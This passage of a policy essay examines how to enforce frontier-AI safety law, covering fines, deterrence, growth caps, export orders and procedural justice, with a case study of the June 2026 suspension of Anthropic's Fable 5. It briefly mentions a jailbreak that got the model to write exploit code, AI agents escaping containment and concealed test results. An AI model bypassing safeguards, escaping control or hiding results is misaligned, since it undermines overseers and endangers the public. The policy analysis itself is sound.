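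Shimshack and Ward attribute this to learning. Mill managers do not know how strict their regulator is, so a fine on a neighbouring mill makes them expect harsher penalties themselves. The penalties they fear may also include bad publicity and a worse relationship with the agency. If a regulator leaves several violations unpunished, managers come to expect weaker enforcement. Because they give most weight to recent events, a regulator's reputation for strictness fades unless it acts again.

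Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional fine had a much larger effect than an additional inspection. The study covered only 44 such notices and orders, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that a stern letter works nearly as well as a penalty. The lead-paint contractors who responded to EPA's letters only had to apply for a certificate, whereas a mill has to change how it runs its treatment plant.

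States did not issue fines at random. A fine might coincide with the arrival of a tougher agency head who also put pressure on mills in other ways, and this wider crackdown would then explain part of the drop. The economists adjusted for lasting differences between states, for the season and year, and for inspectors' tendency to visit troublesome mills, but these adjustments cannot rule out every other explanation. Mills also reported their own discharges, so the effect would be exaggerated if fines mainly led them to under-report. However, reported compliance after a fine did not differ noticeably between months with an inspector present and months without one.

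The finding also has to be reconciled with a survey by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, in which managers who knew most about enforcement were no more likely to report having improved compliance. Managers may not remember, or may not like to admit, that a competitor's fine changed their behaviour, whereas discharge records would show the change anyway. I doubt memory explains the whole gap, though, and the survey also covered other industries.

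The lesson about reputation applies only partly to AI. A mill that heard of a $9,000 fine knew that the next one might be $600,000. Developers in California know that a first violation and a tenth each cost at most $1 million, so a first penalty under SB 53 could raise their estimate of *p* but not of *F*. A developer certain of being caught would still profit from any single breach worth more than $1 million. Developers could learn much more from a first EU fine, because the maximum is much higher and nobody yet knows how close to it the Commission is willing to go.

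### Mills that already complied

In the simple version of Becker's condition, a fine matters only to firms that are breaking the rule or about to break it. The later study tested this using 251 mills in 28 states and 39 fines, with a median fine of $9,000. Most mills were well within the law, discharging on average less than 40% of what their permits allowed. When a regulator fined one mill, many of these compliant mills cut their discharges further.

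When fines become more likely, even a mill with no violations may pay for a wider safety margin. Shimshack and Ward trace this partly to chance. Mills clean their waste water with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and much else, so a manager can choose an average level of pollution but cannot fix the exact one. In an invented example, a mill averages 60% of its limit, and its monthly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It will break the limit in about 2.3% of months. If it lowers its average to 50%, that falls to about 0.6%. In the data, the response to fines was stronger where discharges were riskier. Treatment that removes one pollutant also tends to remove others, which added to the effect.

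AI agents are at least as unpredictable as microorganisms, so a fine for losing control of an agent would give a developer a reason to add a second layer of containment even if the first had never failed.

SB 53 mostly fines companies for failing to do what their own frameworks say. A developer can usually control exactly whether it complies, so it needs little margin. Unlike the mills, it can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less, so larger fines could lead to weaker frameworks. A lawmaker who wants larger fines should first set minimum content for the frameworks, or tie the fines to events, such as escapes and concealed test results, that a company cannot exclude by changing its framework.

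### When the right fine is too large to pay

The legal scholar John Coffee pointed out that meeting Becker's condition can require a fine larger than the company can pay, a problem he called the deterrence trap. Once a fine would take everything the company has, raising it further adds no deterrence, and a company that expects to be ruined either way has no reason to stop at a small violation.

The trap does not arise with the $2 billion fine, because Anthropic could pay it. According to Nolan, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $2 billion is about 1.4% of that. The trap would arise if the state could make the company pay for only one such breach in 300, because the necessary fine would then be $150 billion. It would also arise for a release that a developer expected to decide the race. If that release were worth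 $50 billion and the chance of having to pay were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion.

A developer may also have less cash available than it appears to. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on computing, and it either cannot cancel about 80% of that or must pay for it even if unused, according to the Reuters reporting that Dina summarises. A very large fine could leave such a company badly in need of revenue, and the quickest way to get it is to release the next model.

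The cheapest way out of the trap is to raise *p*, because if the regulator can always prove a breach, the fine only has to be slightly more than the gain. Coffee also suggested having the company pay in new shares instead of cash. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of what Nolan reported investors might pay for Anthropic, a $200 billion penalty would give the state a stake of about 13%. The company would keep its working cash, but the state would become a part-owner of a company it regulates, with a financial interest in the company's next release.

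Fines can also fail to deter catastrophic risks, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $1.5 trillion might consider a release that would earn it $5 billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, a thousandth of its value. The release therefore looks profitable to its owners, although it costs the world a net $10 billion on average.

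A regulator can instead fine the dangerous conduct without waiting for the disaster. In this example, the fine would have to add at least $3.5 billion to the company's expected costs, so with a one-in-four chance of being fined, it would have to be at least $14 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but no maximum fine in the table comes near it. Regulators also can't reliably tell whether the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and the right fine differs a hundredfold between the two. Where a single release could do damage on this scale, a fine is a poor substitute for an order that stops the release.

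### When a fine becomes a price

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini argue that a fine can work as a price. In their example, a day-care centre fines parents who collect their children late. A parent who used to feel guilty about keeping the staff waiting may feel entitled to the extra time after paying for it.

A developer could come to see a $1 million fine as a fee for ignoring an inconvenient promise. This risk is greatest at a company where staff currently keep the promise out of duty. With a small fine in place, the company's lawyers would know how much breaking the promise would cost, and an engineer who argues that breaking it is simply wrong would be less persuasive.

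The evidence from the mills suggests that this need not happen. Their fines were small enough to be treated as prices, yet violations fell, apparently because managers took each fine as a sign of how the regulator would treat them in future. A parent fined for lateness, by contrast, knows that being late again will cost the same. A regulator can avoid setting a price by making a second violation cost much more than the first, as New York does in a small way, and by requiring the company to correct the fault as well as pay. It can also publish a finding that the company broke the law, since a settlement in which the company pays and admits nothing looks much more like a purchase.

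### Taking back the profit

Courts can make a company surrender the profits it made by breaking the rules. California is asking for this in the OpenAI suit, alongside civil penalties. By itself, it cannot deter a company that cares only about money, because at worst the company ends up where it would have been if it had complied. If a company gains $500 million from a violation and has a one-in-four chance of having to hand it back, it keeps $375 million on average.

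Making the company give up its gain, *G*, helps when combined with a fine, *F*. The company then loses *G* + *F* if the regulator wins, which has probability *p*. Its expected loss exceeds its gain when *p*(*G* + *F*) > *G*, so the fine must exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, this lowers the threshold from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. If the regulator were certain to win, any fine would be enough.

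A developer's gain from breaking the rules is hard to estimate. A mill that runs its treatment plant badly saves roughly what it would have cost to run it well. But for a developer, a court would have to estimate how many customers it won by releasing its model a month earlier, and which of them would otherwise have stayed with a rival. If the breach occurred during internal testing, as with the attack on Hugging Face, there may be no sales to trace. The gain then consists of saved security costs and faster research. The company is best placed to calculate this gain, but it is also the least willing to disclose it.

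### Fines that grow by the day

Daily fines suit a violation that the company can end whenever it chooses, such as withholding a document or refusing access to a model. The company cannot treat the penalty as a fixed cost, and the regulator does not need to guess the right total in advance. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

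A fine of $250,000 a day is about two minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Over 90 days it would come to $22.5 million for one violation, which is probably enough to make a developer file an overdue report. It would do little about an early release. A developer earning an extra $500 million a month gains almost $17 million a day, so the state would have to prove 67 simultaneous violations for the fines to match that gain. And once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot end the violation, so a daily fine can no longer make it comply.

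### Who feels the fine

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Rijo notes that Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the restructuring of October 2025. It would therefore bear about $270 million of a $1 billion fine on the group. Shareholders also profit from early releases, so it is fair for them to share the fines for illegal ones. A stronger objection is that they may be unable to prevent illegal releases. Microsoft can make its views known, but Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in how the company is run.

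California has sued the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove the board of OpenAI Group and, according to the complaint, is responsible for overseeing the group's safety practices. A penalty on the Foundation would therefore reach people who could order a change, though it would also take money from a non-profit.

The alternative is to penalize executives personally. An executive who owns 1% of a company bears $20 million of a $2 billion fine and may expect to make more than that if the company wins the race. Losing a bonus or a job, or facing prosecution, would matter more to them, and the company could not treat these penalties as a business expense unless the law let it reimburse the executive.

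The company paid the fines for a mill's excess pollution, but employees who deliberately falsified a discharge report faced criminal penalties, including prison. Shimshack and Ward give this as one reason to trust the mills' figures, though they did not measure the effect of personal liability separately, so it is more an argument than a result. Still, the same division of responsibility makes sense for AI. Competent people can disagree about whether a safeguard was good enough, and punishing those who judged wrong would drive careful people out of safety jobs. Reporting the result a test produced requires no such judgment, so it is reasonable to hold employees personally liable for deliberately falsifying it.

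Whoever had the power to decide on the release should also be liable. If the law punishes only the person who signs the safety report, a company can have a junior manager sign it while someone else makes the release decision. Requiring the chief executive to certify that the report is complete would make that harder. The executive would want to know what the safety team had found before signing, and the team would have a better chance of being heard before the release.

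## Licence withdrawal and orders to stop

A company that expects a fine can still release its model and pay. An order to stop removes that option if the company obeys. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation because the order removes the means of doing harm, whether or not it deters anyone. It can therefore protect the public from a developer that no fine would deter, such as one that expects its next release to decide which company wins the AI race.

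An order to withdraw a model prevents less harm if models with similar capabilities stay on the market. Suppose a model gives criminals a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If nine-tenths of that risk would remain because older models can do much the same, withdrawing the new one prevents only about $100 million of expected damage a year, and its users may well lose more than that.

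### Five kinds of order

| Measure | What the developer may not do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Train a model above a set level without permission | Sell its existing models |
| Approval to release | Sell a new model until an authority agrees | Train the model and use it internally |
| Market recall | Go on selling a model that customers already use | Use the model internally, unless the order forbids it |
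| Cap on growth | Expand beyond a fixed size | Carry on its existing business |
| Export order | Supply foreign countries or foreign nationals | Supply everyone else, if it can tell them apart |

Requiring a licence to train lets officials act before a dangerous model exists, but they have to judge the model before anyone can test it. If developers instead need approval to release a model, officials can examine the finished version. A recall, which the European Commission can order under Article 93 of the AI Act, comes after release, when customers may depend on the product.

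If officials do nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while a model subject only to recall stays on sale. A regulator that is short of staff, evidence or courage will therefore stop more releases under an approval system, including some that it should have allowed.

### Whether a regulator would carry out the threat

A regulator will carry out a threat only if backing down would be worse for it. Recalling a popular model would disrupt the work of millions of people, and perhaps that of the regulator's own government. If the regulator backed down, the danger would remain and every other developer would learn that the threat was empty. Officials might still prefer to back down, and a developer that expects them to has little reason to obey.

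A less severe penalty can deter more than a harsher one if developers think officials are more likely to impose it. Suppose a developer thinks a recall would cost it $10 billion, but sees only a 2% chance that officials would order one if they caught it breaking a rule. The threat of a recall then deters breaches worth up to $200 million to the developer. A two-week hold on its next release might cost it only $500 million. But if it thinks officials are 80% likely to impose one, the threat of a hold deters breaches worth up to $400 million.

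Older regulators have used their most severe powers sparingly. The pollution authorities in Shimshack and Ward's first study of pulp mills fined only about one violation in 18, and a fine is much milder than closing a mill. OSHA has to ask a federal court to close a dangerous workplace. Mine inspectors have more power and routinely order miners out of an unsafe area until the operator fixes the problem.

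Since 1977 the Mine Safety and Health Administration has also had a stronger power over repeat offenders. Once it finds a "pattern of violations" at a mine, it orders miners out of the affected area after each new serious violation. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general published a report called *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority*. The power had gone unused even though some mines were repeat offenders. The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia had a long record of violations before an explosion there killed 29 miners in April 2010. The agency first put the power into effect in 2011.

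### Growth caps at Wells Fargo and Boeing

A cap on growth avoids much of the credibility problem because existing customers keep their service. The longest test of such a cap began in February 2018, after employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, trying to meet sales quotas, had opened accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

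The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it in June 2025, after the bank had improved its risk management and completed an outside review, and the Federal Reserve had made its own assessment. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) found, after two outside reviews, that the improvements were effective.

The asset cap was expensive for Wells Fargo. Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, the assets of other large American banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. If Wells Fargo had matched even the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets. It earned roughly 1% on its assets in 2025, so the missing growth could have been worth over $3.5 billion a year by the end of that period. By comparison, National Mortgage News'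 *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that the bank paid about $5 billion in penalties and compensation for the whole accounts scandal. The $3.5 billion estimate is on the high side, because the bank found other ways to make money. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, cites research showing that it kept household deposits and gave up larger corporate ones, many of them to regional banks.

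It is harder to say whether the cap reformed the bank. An analyst told Muccigrosso that Wells Fargo had been "incredibly careful" to get it removed, which suggests the managers took it seriously. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination*). No comparable bank went through the same scandal without a cap, so nobody can separate the cap's effect from the effects of new managers and constant inspection. In September 2024, while the cap was still in place, another regulator found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering.

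Politics may also have helped end the cap on Wells Fargo. Regulators ended seven other enforcement actions against the bank within five months in 2025, under a new administration. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee called the Federal Reserve's decision "embarrassing and unwarranted" and asked it to restore the cap at once.

The Federal Reserve had already relaxed the cap once because the public needed the bank. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, Wells Fargo said the cap kept it from lending more to struggling small businesses. Axios' *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions* (2020) reports that the Federal Reserve allowed the bank to exceed the cap, but only to make loans under the government's aid programme. A developer could expect similar treatment if a hospital system or an army needed more of its models. But because the exception was narrow, the Federal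 Reserve was able to keep the rest of the cap for another five years.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used two different orders against Boeing. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off a 737-9 MAX in mid-flight, and the agency grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day. On January 24, the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance process that would let each plane fly again, but refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. The limit on production kept Boeing under pressure to fix the factory after the inspected planes returned to service.

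Boeing had been working to stabilise output at 38 jets a month and planned to speed up. Air Freight News reports that the FAA also stopped work on a new assembly line and would not approve an expansion until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The agency put more inspectors in the factories, told Boeing to write a comprehensive safety plan, and tracked measures of production quality (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*). In October 2025, after nearly 21 months, it allowed Boeing to build 42 a month.

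For much of 2024, Boeing built fewer than the 38 aircraft a month that the cap allowed, partly because of a strike that lasted more than seven weeks. The cap can hardly have reduced output in those months. It did give Boeing a reason to satisfy the inspectors before trying to raise production. But the inspections and the safety plan started at almost the same time as the cap, so any improvement in quality could have come from them.

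A regulator could impose a similar cap on an AI developer by letting it sell its current models but not a more capable one until an outside reviewer confirmed that it had fixed a fault. The regulator could also cap sales, which would hurt the fastest-growing company most, unlike a fine based on last year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 and reached $17 billion in the third quarter. Holding sales at the earlier level would have cost it nearly $9 billion in revenue that quarter, about six times the EU fine it might face in 2027.

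For the same reason, a cap lasting close to seven years could put a developer out of business. A regulator would need to set conditions that a competent company could meet in weeks or months, and have reviewers ready to check whether it has met them. Otherwise the company will put its effort into getting the cap overturned.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped the sale of a frontier model for the first time in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times, and that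 officials had not objected.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

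Anthropic did not withdraw the two models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

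Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lutnick did give a legal ground, writing that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users would get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, names China and Russia among the countries that worried officials. But Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out that Lutnick did not mention the jailbreak or cybersecurity.

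The government's fuller account came from statements made outside the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon". A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

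In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

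Anthropic thought the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders need to ask. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

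If those tests are right, the order prevented almost no harm from the reported technique, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that someone would soon unlock the model's more dangerous abilities. Stopping a model before that happens is a sensible use of incapacitation, but it requires better evidence than a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models offer.

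The government eased the order in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to it. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

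Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter blocked harmless coding requests more often too, so ordinary users bore part of the burden of the settlement.

### Feasibility and compliance

The June order shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Anthropic did not comply with a request but complied with an order the same day. It did so because of the threat of prosecution, although it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and could not risk a long fight with the US government.

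The order was also less disruptive than it looked. Anthropic said it had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but the model was only three days old and the company's older models stayed available, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. After six months, far more would have, and officials might have hesitated to issue the order. A regulator could limit the disruption by requiring developers to maintain an older model that can replace a withdrawn one.

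Even so, neither side wanted the ban to last. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Developers may conclude that the government will stop a model quickly but also settle quickly.

The case cannot show whether the threat of withdrawal makes developers follow safety rules. Nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a rule, so there was no violation to correct and no change in compliance to measure. Officials objected to a weakness in a product, and the company disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic did promise the government earlier access to its models and more help with testing, but said this built on nearly two years of joint work.

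Other developers noticed the order. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and one person familiar with the order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". This is evidence that developers obey officials, which may have little to do with safety. A developer that fears having its next release blocked has no particular reason to run its internal tests more carefully, and the Hugging Face attack came only weeks after the order.

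The legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement on a single company, but a customer who types a question to Fable never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such use as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because it believed existing law did not cover such access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the order a week later. The department might not win if a developer with less to lose took it to court.

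### Licensing by statute

The idea of licensing frontier AI predates all of the current AI safety laws. In 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and discussed licences as one way to enforce the standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing to the US Senate the same year. Critics worried that licences would protect large developers from new competitors, and Congress did not act.

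The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process in which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The process looked less voluntary after the order against Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler how he would get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. One person familiar with the case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

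Members of Congress have since put forward three main bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
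- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

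The MONITOR Act comes closest to solving the credibility problem, because withholding approval takes nothing away from existing users. Making every developer wait for the same review would also ease the assurance problem. But a slow or timid regulator could hold back useful models, including those that defenders need against attackers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked, and the June order had the same fault. A threat can make a company comply with a rule only if the company knows what the rule is. Without binding standards, a developer's safest course is to find out what officials currently want.

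Developers say they could accept a licensing law. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. During the ban, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power under a fair and clear statute. Whether the June order was fair is a separate question from whether it worked.

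### Where an order cannot reach

A recall cannot remove copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as hardware that inspectors can track by serial number. There is no such chokepoint for a file that anyone can copy, so regulators have to control open-weight models by licensing their training or requiring approval before release. Frontier training does have a physical chokepoint, because it needs enormous numbers of chips in a few data centres.

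An order that covers only sales also leaves the developer free to use the model internally. If a company wants a new model mainly to speed up its own research, a ban on selling it reduces revenue but removes little of the danger. The June order did restrict use inside Anthropic, but only for foreign nationals, so American researchers could apparently keep using the model. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could lock out some of the people needed to fix the fault.

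An order against an internal model would have to cover running it as well as selling it, and outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has obeyed. Evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, could check, and so could a cloud company that rents out the computers, if the order also named the cloud company. A regulator might allow a small, supervised team to keep working on the model, because a complete shutdown would also stop work to make it safe.

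Strict orders may also push development abroad. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would lead Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to develop its own AI. Neither reaction shows that anyone moved. Building a frontier model also takes money and chips that few countries have. A short hold on one release is unlikely to drive a company out of its largest market, but a ban that competitors abroad do not face might. Before stopping a model, a regulator should at least test whether a foreign or open-weight model can already do the same things. Anthropic did this testing in less than three weeks in June.

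## Procedural justice

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours of the June order, although it thought the order was a mistake. A threat of prosecution works well when officials can see at once whether a company has obeyed, but less well for internal tests and safety decisions that nobody outside the company observes. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people will follow a rule even when no one is watching if they think the authority behind it is entitled to obedience. He says they judge this mostly by how fairly the authority treats them.

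### Tyler's argument

Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority reaches and carries out a decision. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide for public health researchers, divides it into fair decision-making, which depends on voice and neutrality, and fair personal treatment, which depends on trust and respect. The theory has four steps, which Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, summarise before testing it on companies:

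1. An official hears a person's side, applies the same rules to everyone and decides on the facts.
2. The person feels like a respected member of the community and comes to see the authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to make such decisions.
3. The person therefore feels obliged to obey, even when the decision is unwelcome.
4. The person obeys without supervision and puts pressure on others to do the same.

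Tyler treats moral agreement with a rule and the legitimacy of the authority behind it as separate reasons to obey. An executive who thinks a reporting rule is pointless may still follow it if the regulator seems legitimate.

A fair procedure can produce a result the developer dislikes. A regulator acts fairly if it reads a developer's evidence and answers its main objections, even if it then refuses to approve its model. Approving a model because the chief executive called a minister is unfair, even though the developer gets what it wanted. Fairness also does not require leniency. A regulator that waives one company's fine without explanation is unfair to any rival that paid in full for the same breach.

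### Australian nursing homes

The first quantitative test of the theory on organisations came from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government took over inspections from the states. A team that included a trained nurse spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on 31 standards of care. The team then discussed its ratings with the staff and agreed a plan to correct any faults, and the home had six weeks to object to the final report.

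Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, compared nursing homes' ratings at two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. After the second, they sent questionnaires to the 238 directors who had been in charge throughout, and 83% replied. The table shows how strongly each element of fairness correlated with directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and whether it predicted an improvement in the home's ratings.

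| Element | What it meant | Correlation with satisfaction | Predicted improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Inspectors listened, and the director had some influence on the ratings | 0.44 | Yes |
| Ethicality | Inspectors respected the director's rights | 0.46 | No |
| Correctability | The director could get mistakes and unfair treatment put right | 0.44 | No |
| Consistency | Inspectors judged different homes in the same way | 0.38 | No |
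| Impartiality | Inspectors showed no bias over race, sex, age or nationality | 0.27 | No |
| Accuracy | The director agreed with the ratings | 0.08 | No |
| All except accuracy | Combined score | 0.54 | No |

Satisfaction was almost unrelated to how well a home had scored, with a correlation of 0.01 for the first set of ratings and 0.15 for the second. This supports Tyler's claim that people care more about the process than the outcome. But homes whose directors thought the process fair did not improve noticeably more than others. Each extra point on the combined ten-point scale was associated with only 0.15 more standards met, too little to distinguish from zero. An AI regulator that judged its work by developers' satisfaction could therefore think it was succeeding while developers' safety practices stayed the same.

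Control, which is close to what Tyler calls voice, was the exception, and Makkai and Braithwaite had expected it to matter most. However, the directors answered after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have been more likely to remember that inspectors listened. Persuasive directors may also have talked inspectors into better ratings without improving care. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that this explains the whole result, because independent inspectors who rated 50 of the homes gave very similar scores.

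The inspectors' use of praise had a clearer effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the praise a team reported using was associated with about one and a half more standards met out of 31. Praise differed from politeness in this respect, since directors' ratings of the inspectors' courtesy did not predict improvement. The finding on praise is a further reason for an AI regulator to publish good results as well as bad ones.

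Fear of punishment predicted improvement no better than the combined fairness score did. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai's related study of 410 chief executives, found some evidence that a higher chance of detection improves compliance, but none that the likelihood or severity of sanctions affects it.

On average, the Australian nursing home directors agreed with 28.5 of their 31 ratings, and 84% said the inspectors had shown no bias. Because nearly all of them felt fairly treated, the study can provide little evidence about the effects of unfair treatment. Frontier developers and officials disagree much more about whether decisions are accurate and consistent, so accuracy and consistency may matter more in AI than they did in nursing homes.

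American nursing homes provide some evidence that fairness matters to for-profit businesses. *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket* found better service in homes where managers thought that regulation was fair, inspectors were effective and the rules were useful. This held in for-profit and nonprofit homes but not in public ones. Good service could also partly explain the managers' views, because managers of good homes probably receive better reports, which gives them more reason to think well of inspectors.

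### Trust and power in tax collection

Tax investigations test the theory on people with much more reason to be angry. For *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, Murphy surveyed 2,292 Australians whom the tax office had accused of avoiding tax through investment schemes. She argues that when people see a regulator acting fairly, they trust its motives and defer to its decisions voluntarily. Her *Procedural justice and tax compliance* reports interviews with 29 investors, many of whom said they had defied demands for back taxes because they thought the tax office had handled the matter unfairly.

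These investors are a hard test because the outcome was bad for all of them. But people who owe a large bill have an obvious reason to call the process unfair, and a single survey cannot show whether they felt it was unfair before or after they decided not to pay.

Their position also resembled, in one way, that of a developer accused of breaking its own framework. In *Regulating more effectively*, Murphy notes that the legality of an aggressive tax arrangement is often unclear. An investor who believed a scheme was lawful may see the tax bill as a retroactive change in the rules. OpenAI could see a penalty for GPT-5.3-Codex the same way if it sincerely believed its own reading of the safeguards. The state would be more likely to persuade the company to accept a penalty if it explained why that reading was wrong.

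Trust alone does not bring in much tax from people determined to evade it. The Austrian psychologist Erich Kirchler and colleagues combined trust with enforcement in their "slippery slope" framework. Trust in the authorities produces voluntary compliance, while their power to detect and punish evasion produces enforced compliance. Compliance falls if both decline, but enough of either can sustain it. The two also affect each other. For example, an audit aimed at real cheats can increase honest taxpayers' trust in the system, while an arbitrary one can reduce it.

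Researchers usually test the framework by describing an imaginary country whose tax authority is trusted or distrusted, powerful or weak, and asking people how much tax they would pay there. People in many countries have said they would pay more if the authority was trusted, and also if it was powerful. Because the researchers assign the descriptions, these experiments are better than ordinary surveys at showing whether trust and power affect people's answers. But they measure what people say they would do with imaginary money. The review *Voluntary Tax Compliance* also finds that people who trust their own government are generally more willing to pay tax.

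The same idea can extend Becker's condition for fines. Suppose a company's managers would give up an amount *L* to obey an authority they consider legitimate. The company then complies if

*pF* + *L* > *G*.

Suppose the gain, *G*, is $10 million, the expected fine, *pF*, is $8 million and *L* is $3 million. The company obeys because *pF* and *L* add up to $11 million, which is more than *G*. If an arbitrary crackdown raises the expected fine to $9 million but destroys the managers' respect for the regulator, *L* falls to zero and the company stops obeying.

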